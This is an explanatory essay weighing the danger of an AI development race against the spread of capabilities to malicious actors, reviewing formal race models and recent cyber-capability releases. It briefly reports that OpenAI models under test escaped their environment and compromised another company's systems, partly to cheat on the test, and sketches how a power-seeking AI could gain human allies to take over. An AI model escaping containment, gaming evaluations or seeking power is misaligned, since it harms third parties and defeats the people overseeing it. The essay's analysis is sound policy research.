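# Is the greater danger from advanced AI the race to be first or the spread of capabilities to malicious actors?

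## The two dangers and what separates them

Advanced AI systems can write software, carry out research tasks and find security flaws in the programs that banks, hospitals and power grids run on. People who expect serious harm from such systems disagree about its main source. Some hold the race view, that the main danger comes from the competition to build the most advanced AI first and from who wins. They focus on the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, released or not. Others hold the misuse-timing view, that the main danger comes later, when a dangerous capability that one company had to itself reaches criminals, terrorists or hostile states. On this view, the danger depends on how soon malicious actors can use the capability and whether defences are ready by then.

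Few writers deny either danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a widely discussed proposal for American policy, lists rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems as threats to national security. Writers disagree about which of the two dangers is greater, and the disagreement matters because some of the remedies conflict.

### One capability, four dates

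Breaking into computers shows the difference well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates it into finding a vulnerability (a weakness in a program's code) and building an exploit (a working attack that uses the weakness). A defender who finds a vulnerability can fix it without building an exploit, but an attacker needs to do both. Until recently, few people had the expertise to do either.

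Four dates matter for any dangerous capability. For AI systems that build exploits on their own, they fell roughly as follows.

| Date | When it came for exploit-building |
|---|---|
| The first developer has the capability | April 2026 |
| Rival developers have it | April 2026 |
| Anyone can download it | August 2026 |
| Defences are ready | Not yet |

The first developer was the American company Anthropic, which announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in one case the model found and combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, so that someone with ordinary access to a machine could take complete control of it. The ability came suddenly. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while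 Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had been using the model for some weeks before announcing it, so the capability existed somewhat earlier than the public date. Such delays will be common, since developers can keep a model to themselves for as long as they like.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had observed, and both did so in April. The lead is the gap between the first developer and the next, measured in months or in capability. Going by public dates, OpenAI closed that gap in under a month.

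Both of those models were closed. Their users send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can watch for abuse, block it and cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does), then run and modify it. As AISI points out, release is irreversible. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines, where the developer can't monitor or withdraw them.

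The Chinese company Z.ai launched an open-weight model of this kind, GLM-5.3, in August. It had held the model back for two weeks of extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and had at first given access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. The availability lag, meaning the time from a capability's first appearance at the frontier to the day almost anyone can use it without safeguards, was between four and five months in this case. Some attackers may not have to wait that long, since a capable intelligence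 service might steal a closed model's parameters or get around its safeguards.

The last date is the vaguest. For a software flaw to stop mattering, someone has to find it, the program's maintainers have to write a fix, and users have to install it. The time between a fix being published and reaching users, called the patch gap, is dangerous because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes that users did not yet have into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each. A browser that updates itself may close the gap in days or weeks, but a hospital with old equipment may take years. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave its first partners, roughly 50 organisations, early access to Mythos Preview so that they could start on repairs, and added about 150 more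 in June. But it warned at the outset that the defensive work might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months.

Repairing flaws is only one part of being ready. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given degree. This includes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup within an hour has partly adapted, even if it has not repaired any flaws.

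People who hold the race view watch the first two dates because they care about who develops the capability first, how close the next developer is, and which precautions both skip. People who hold the misuse-timing view watch the last two. If defences are ready before anyone can download the capability, its spread does little damage, and they can stop worrying about it. That wouldn't reassure people who hold the race view, because a developer in a hurry could lose control of its own system before any outsider has a copy.

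### Two claims inside the race view

The race view contains two claims that people often treat as one. Hendrycks and colleagues make them in consecutive sentences. The first is that a state that hurries may lose control of its AI and so endanger every other state. The second is that a state that hurries and succeeds threatens the survival of its peers. Either danger could exist without the other.

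The first claim, the safety claim, is that competition lowers safety whoever wins. It could be true even if all the competitors had equally good intentions, because testing a model takes time, and a developer with a rival close behind may lose its place by taking that time. Every developer might prefer that they all test for longer, but none would want to be the only one doing it. Formal models of AI races describe this trade-off precisely. The harm people usually have in mind is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. This requires no malicious actor. In July 2026, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, partly to cheat on the test.

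The who-wins claim is that it matters who wins the race. It rests on first-mover advantage, the gain a developer or state gets from reaching a capability before its rivals. That gain may range from a year of good sales to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. At the upper level, which they call a "strategic monopoly", nuclear deterrence itself fails and the fate of the other states depends on the winner's will. They think AI could lead to a strategic monopoly because superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up all later military innovation,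 turning a lead in AI into a lead in everything else.

This claim could be true even if every developer were perfectly careful, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants could still help its owner rule other people.

The two claims call for different policies. If the danger is that competition lowers safety, the natural remedy is pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and institutions can catch up. If the danger depends on who wins, the remedy depends on who is choosing it. A government that trusts itself and expects to win has a reason to speed up. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it announced Mythos Preview, writing that the new cyber capabilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A government that expects to lose has a reason to sabotage the leader, and Hendrycks and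 colleagues base their theory of deterrence on the expectation that it would threaten to do so. Someone who trusts none of the contestants may also want to slow everyone down, though for a different reason than people who fear accidents.

Under the safety claim, a big lead is mildly good because the leader has time to stop and test, but under the who-wins claim it is either very good or very bad, depending on who has it. Many people hold both claims and so must look for a pace that is slow enough to be safe and fast enough to stay ahead, though no such pace may exist.

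### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The misuse-timing view doesn't split in this way, but it has a different difficulty because the cost of AI changes over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner notes that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls dramatically once someone has reached it. She writes that often only a couple of years pass between when a task needs a world-class computing cluster and when a laptop with a high-end gaming chip can do it.

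A policy can therefore aim at either a frontier target or a fixed-capability target. A frontier target is whatever is most advanced at the time. Reaching it stays expensive as the technology advances, so only a few organisations can do it and a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. The cost of reaching it falls over time, so the number of people a government would have to watch grows every year.

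Toner compares AI to nuclear weapons. If the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking, inspectors could at first watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. She argues that this progression, which did not happen with uranium, is normal for AI.

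The danger from a race depends on how developers' systems compare with each other, while the danger from misuse depends on what a system can do in absolute terms. A developer gains power over its rivals by having something they lack, and that power fades when they catch up, however capable its system still is. But a model that can break into a water utility can still do so when it is three generations out of date, as long as the utility has not changed its defences.

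The same policy can help against one danger and be nearly useless against the other. Toner's example is export controls on advanced chips. They can plausibly limit how many players build the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model, but they can't prevent someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. Nonproliferation more generally means restricting chips, model weights or access to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Toner thinks it can buy time against misuse but cannot work indefinitely, and she wants society to use that time, which she calls the adaptation buffer, to prepare.

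One objection is that the frontier matters for misuse too, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner accepts this in part and treats that advantage as one element of preparing for a capability's spread. In the exploit case, a newer model helps a good deal with finding flaws but much less with getting a hospital to install the fix. A race can also make misuse worse even if no one at the frontier is careless. When the developers behind the leader compete harder and some of them publish their weights, the availability lag gets shorter and defenders have less time to prepare.

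Toner leaves loss of control out of her argument. She notes that societies have long experience with bad actors getting new tools but none with machines more capable than people, so she is much less confident that adapting over time would work for that risk.

### Three meanings of "main"

Two people can agree on every fact so far and still disagree about which danger is the main one, because "main" can mean at least three things. The main danger can be the one with the largest expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size), the one that arrives earliest, or the one that the same extra effort, such as another billion dollars or another year of a legislature's attention, would reduce most.

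The larger danger may not be the one that comes first or the one that effort reduces most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a race has a 2% chance of ending in a catastrophe of size 1,000, and that misuse has a 60% chance of causing harm of size 20, several years sooner. The expected harm is then 20 from the race and 12 from misuse. Suppose also that the same amount of effort could lower either the chance of the race catastrophe from 2% to 1.9% or the chance of the misuse harm from 60% to 45%. It would prevent 1 unit of expected harm in the first case and 3 in the second. Someone deciding where to spend money should then spend it on preventing misuse, even if they believe the race is the greater threat.

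That ranking could easily change. If rival governments became willing to sign an agreement they could verify, the same effort might cut the chance of the race catastrophe from 2% to 1% and save 10 units, even with no other change in either danger. The answer also depends on who is making the effort. A hospital's security officer can do nothing about a race between states but can patch the hospital's machines, which a diplomat negotiating over data centres can do little about.

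## Why a race could make developers neglect safety

According to the safety claim, competition makes developers less careful, whoever wins. Since 2013, economists, philosophers and political scientists have built mathematical models of the race to find out when that would be true and how much less careful developers would be. In most of these models, competitors take more risk than a single organisation would in their place. In some, the prospect of a severe enough catastrophe stops the race, but in one, the severity makes no difference.

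### A race with one decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

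Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Enmity needn't involve ill will, since a company that would lose most of its business to the winner also has high enmity. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

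Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capabilities. To overtake the leader, the second team has to set its safety below the leader's by slightly more than the lead in capability. It then wins, and its expected payoff is roughly the leader's safety minus the lead. If it stays behind instead, the leader wins, and the second team's expected payoff is the leader's safety multiplied by (1 − enmity). The leader can raise its safety until these two payoffs are equal:

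leader's safety − lead = leader's safety × (1 − enmity)

This simplifies to

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

with a maximum of 1, because nobody can be safer than totally safe.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to drop its safety level to 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3, the same as it gets by letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a level just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind. The leader would therefore lose the race by being that careful. Doubling the enmity to 1 cuts the leader's safety level to 0.3 and raises the risk to 70%. Keeping the enmity at 0.5 but shrinking the lead to 0.1 raises the risk to 80%. At the same enmity, a leader ahead by 0.5 or more takes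 every precaution.

Extra teams make this worse because they shrink the leader's average lead over the second-place team. If teams draw their capabilities at random from a fixed range, that average lead is the width of the range divided by one more than the number of teams, so it falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

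| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners on safety and the strong ones don't, so the winner is reckless only if every team happens to be weak. When teams know everyone's capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often.

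Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own.

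Later work weakens the information result further. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) finds that revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they turn out to be far apart and more if they turn out to be close. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), traces the 2013 result to the assumption that the highest score always wins. Under that assumption even a tiny edge decides the race, so close rivals have a lot to gain from cutting corners. If luck also plays a part, they have less to gain, and public knowledge of capabilities is often safer.

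The same draft drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race then becomes more dangerous, partly because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer safety precautions, and partly because each team is tempted to leave safety to the others.

The result about the number of teams has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). It finds that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and AGI is riskier when it arrives. In the model, firms in a market above a certain size also keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

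### Rivals who can respond to each other

In all these models, each team decides once. Real developers can watch their rivals and change course, and some say they would slow down if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

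Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms could slow down. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capability, from a full stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparation, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) never falls as the firm moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability grows.

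The firms can race, which means always going at full speed, or they can pace. If they are level at the threshold, pacing means advancing together as fast as safety does. Which of these lasts depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a proportional rate of 2, each unit of its rival's progress lowers that profit at a proportional rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' full speed.

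If both firms race, each gains half a unit more capability per unit of time than if both pace, and its profit grows faster by (2 − 1) × ½, or 0.5. When the hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger, and pacing can't last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 2 × ½, or 1, in profit growth, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. So slowing down alone is worthwhile only when the hazard is above 1, and permanent racing is then no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither wants to if it expects the other to keep racing.

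Even a small advantage from racing can lead a developer to race. In one numerical case from this middle region, a leader facing a rival who will always race chooses to race at once because doing so earns it about 1.5% more than slowing down until the rival catches up.

Firms are more inclined to pace themselves when the hazard is greater, when safety progresses faster, and when they care more about the future. But if the leader is already far above the safety threshold, it prefers to race forever even when the hazard is high, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and spending too long in danger. So firms that could have paced themselves from the start may be unable to do so later.

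Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to earn money, only after a lag. If the lag is six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival sees anything. In the middle region, if the hazard is capped, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview privately for some weeks before announcing it, which was a short lag of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the lag by tracking internal models.

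This result is compatible with the 2013 finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, because that finding assumes each team decides only once. A team that knows a rival is close can then use that knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. If firms can respond to each other, a firm that sees a rival show restraint can do the same in return.

Even then, it isn't always better for firms to see more of what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they don't race without end, provided there is a point at which each would stop if the other did. They still go at least as far as a monopolist would. In one numerical example, a firm whose rival stayed at its starting level would stop at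 a technology level of about 1.9, while two competing firms can go on to about 3.5.

If news of a stop travels too slowly, a firm that stops loses ground to a rival who keeps going and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. Racing until disaster can then be an equilibrium. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a type that will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both possible, and somewhat faster news can make things worse because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when news travels faster still.

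### How much of the speed comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race between three labs during a takeoff, defined as the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab keeps 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses a share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning.

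Gan compares racing with a common rule, which sets a single research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. In each case, Gan measures how much total hazard a month of delay must remove before the decision-maker accepts it. Under the common rule, 0.25 percentage points is enough, which just makes up for getting the money a month later. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, meaning that a lab that speeds up endangers all three labs' futures but counts only its own. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 points.

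| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes about 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first, because the hazard externality magnifies every private gain from speed, including the gain from winning. If the externality is removed first, the labs face a 33% chance of catastrophe, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%,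 that average falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

Gan didn't measure most of the inputs. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offered them as judgments. Gan assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value and that computing power doubles every six months. Gan also fixed the research share at 50%, then calculated how strongly the prize must reward early arrival for racing labs to choose that share. Much of the contest's large effect on the result therefore comes from setting the racing speed in advance. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, labs won't settle on a 50% share however strong the contest is. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5% to 10%, although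 an estimate that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general one.

The comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages. If one lab alone cuts its capability research to the share set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from the full rule. Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect, because the labs still race with the rest of their computing power. When every lab has to spend 25% on safety, the racers raise their capability research to the remaining 75%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

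Gan finds that if every lab immediately open-sourced all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, so both the race and the externality would disappear. A lab working in private gets the whole benefit of its extra speed but counts only part of the harm. When all labs share one frontier, the speed and the danger it adds are spread in the same proportion, so labs would choose to slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, open releases come late and leave some research private, and both the delay and the secrecy give labs a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach malicious actors and foreign rivals, the latter of whom Gan leaves out of the model.

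### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger does not favour restraint once a race to AGI is under way, although it generally does in the models discussed so far. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a development cost and, if the system turns out to be safe, takes most or all of the prize. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same ruin.

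Suppose the prize is worth 100, development costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, each player loses 500 if ruin occurs, and only the leader gets the prize. The leader's expected payoff is 80 from the prize, minus 100 from the risk of ruin (20% of 500), minus 10 for development, which makes −30. The follower's is −100, because it faces the same risk of ruin. The leader expects to lose by deploying, but in this comparison it would expect to lose 70 more by following.

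If ruin were ten times as bad, the leader would expect −930 and the follower −1,000. The difference would still be 70, because the loss from ruin appears in both payoffs and cancels when a player compares them. With these numbers, a player prefers leading to following whenever the prize exceeds 12.5, however bad ruin would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 137.5 in the original case, or 1,262.5 with the worse ruin. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and this higher threshold, which widens as ruin gets worse, the suicide region, because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

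Tan also considers players who each believe they are more careful than their rival, as the heads of several AI companies appear to believe. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, then letting the rival lead means a greater risk of ruin as well as losing the prize. In the original example, this belief raises the advantage of leading from 70 to 120, or to 570 if ruin is ten times as bad. The players most afraid of a catastrophe then have the most reason to hurry, so a smaller disaster that frightened everyone could speed up the race.

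The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival would then deploy at the same moment the player would have and, in the basic version, with an equally risky system, so waiting can't prevent ruin. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so striking becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive.

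If both players could hold back, each would get 0 in the original example, which is better than the −30 from deploying, and the severity of ruin would again affect their choices. Each player would wait unless it expected the other to deploy, in which case it would try to deploy first. Tan accepts a version of this point. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival was far from being able to deploy, the leader could ignore the threat and wait until deployment was worth the risk. But Tan expects the rush to return once both players are close to being able to deploy, unless they have agreed to share the prize, since equal shares would remove any gain from being first.

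### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about states developing superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a pausing state that wins has none. The result depends mainly on how harmful losing control would be relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1.

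Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for the harm from losing control when the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and technological uncertainty is at the lowest level they plot. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, each state does better to pause even if the other races. Between these thresholds, each state wants to do what the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. If the loser instead gets 30% of the value of a safe victory, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

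A state can benefit from pausing even if its rival races, because it may still win, with a chance of about 18% in this example, and its victory would be safe. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both states race, about 12% if one does, and zero if neither does. Because a state's own choice changes the danger in the moratorium model, the harm from a catastrophe affects whether it does better to race or pause. In Tan's basic model, that harm cancels out of the decision because the chance of ruin is the same whichever player deploys.

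Unequal rivals are harder to stop from racing. If the stronger state would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause whatever the other does once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.4. The weaker state pauses too only if that harm exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are more hopeful about some such cases. They find that a lagging state that isn't very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

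Roussel and colleagues may make restraint look better than it is. In their model, a pause is a slower and perfectly safe way to build superintelligence, and one of the two states still wins. A real moratorium might produce no winner for decades, or one state might break it in secret. They base their 15% figure on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, but such answers don't yield 15%. Although they cite public letters, opinion polls and AI safety summits as signs that fear of losing control is growing, these don't show how a government would weigh that fear against defeat by a rival.

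### What the models take for granted

Tan could be right about one stage of a race, and Roussel and colleagues about another. Early on, when neither player can finish soon and each can see what the other is doing, holding back can lower the danger, and the players have more reason to do so if the possible catastrophe is worse. Near the end, a player who is sure that its rival will deploy within days can prevent very little by waiting. Which description fits depends on facts about the players that can't be derived mathematically, above all how much each can see and what it believes the other will do.

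The value of winning is just as uncertain. Tan assumes that whoever builds AGI first dominates everyone else and leaves the loser with roughly nothing. In the 2013 model, losing is nearly as bad as a disaster when enmity is high. If second place is worth a good deal, the pressure to cut corners falls in every model that includes its value.

The models also treat each company or government as one person with one goal. Roussel and colleagues point out that a government facing an election may prefer a short-term success to what would be best for the country. Similarly, a company could release a system this quarter because its investors want it to, whatever its safety staff think.

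A less obvious assumption is that delay improves safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team becomes safer by accepting a lower score. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the safety threshold rise at a steady rate whatever the firms do, and in Tan's model the chance of a safe system grows with research time. Gan shows that if safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the dangerous period, and neither racing labs nor anyone setting a common rule would choose to do it. How much a month of delay would improve safety in practice is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether safety researchers need the newest models for their work.

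Finally, the catastrophe in these models comes from the developers' own systems. The models don't include anyone stealing or downloading an AI system, or using one to attack a hospital. Even with perfectly measured inputs, they could not show whether the race is more dangerous than the spread of capabilities to malicious actors.

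## Why it could matter who gets there first

The value of winning is an assumed input in the race models. People who argue that it matters who wins think this value could be enormous, because a lead of a few months in AI might give the winner power over everyone else, and the winner might keep that power for good.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, which is one big enough for complete world domination. He thought a project that reached superintelligence months before the next one might have time to stop all its competitors and become a "singleton", a single power that nobody can challenge. How advanced its technology would have to be depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough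 today.

### From a short lead to lasting power

A lead of months can matter this much only if it grows before rivals catch up. Those who expect it to grow usually argue that AI will take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. In theory, they would do the work of a million researchers. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

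Suppose a leader automates its research in this way six months before its rival does, and in those six months makes as much progress as would once have taken five years. If the rival then moves just as fast, it stays six months behind, but that gap now represents five years of progress at the old pace. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same point about companies that use their models internally for months before releasing them.

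Many AI researchers consider such a speed-up plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

The leader then has to turn better AI into power. A country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to dominate, so much of the argument concerns ways to disarm it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention technology that locates submarines, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to prevent retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had raised similar fears in his 2024 essay *The free world must prevail*. Rendall and colleagues cite that essay for the claim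 that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Getting there first could also bring economic strength. AI systems that do the work of skilled employees would let countries turn money into labour, so a country's stock of chips might come to matter as much as its population once did. Forethought suggests that a front-runner with a big enough lead could protect it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their projects.

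In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast gains in capability could be decisive, especially if they surprised everyone. Without such gains, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

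Frontier projects have since grown larger than the one in that example. Forethought cites an estimate that a single training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A project that starts with a hundred times the resources needs only a hundredth of the proportional increase to reach the same level. But surprise has become less likely now that governments talk openly about winning in AI.

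The favourite historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the position of a country that alone has superintelligence. Members of Grace's reading group argued over the example. A few hundred men did defeat an empire, but epidemics killed many of their opponents, and large numbers of local people joined them because they mistakenly expected to benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that an AI seeking power could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions. If so, it could win without being stronger than everyone else combined, but only if the others stayed divided.

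### If an authoritarian state wins

Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch and arrest other people, which has limited what they can do. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that powerful AI could remove this limit by automating repression. The company considers the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome. The paper's early example of automated repression is Xinjiang, where state security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications against ethnic minorities.

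The paper also makes a military case. Anthropic writes that when a model gains a new ability to find software flaws or coordinate drone swarms, the government that controls it can field that ability in "weeks, not years". If a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, China's government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

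Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. With that lead, China would not match a 2028 breakthrough model until 2029 or 2030. The lead is much shorter now. In May, the company estimated it to be "at least several months" but called such estimates uncertain. GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind Mythos Preview in building exploits. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan likewise write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months.

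The gap in computing power is far wider. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic gives two reasons why Chinese models have stayed close anyway. Chinese companies smuggle American chips or use them in data centres abroad, and American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The companies also use distillation, collecting the answers of American models, often through thousands of fake accounts, and training their own models to imitate them. One study estimates that if Washington tightened its restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

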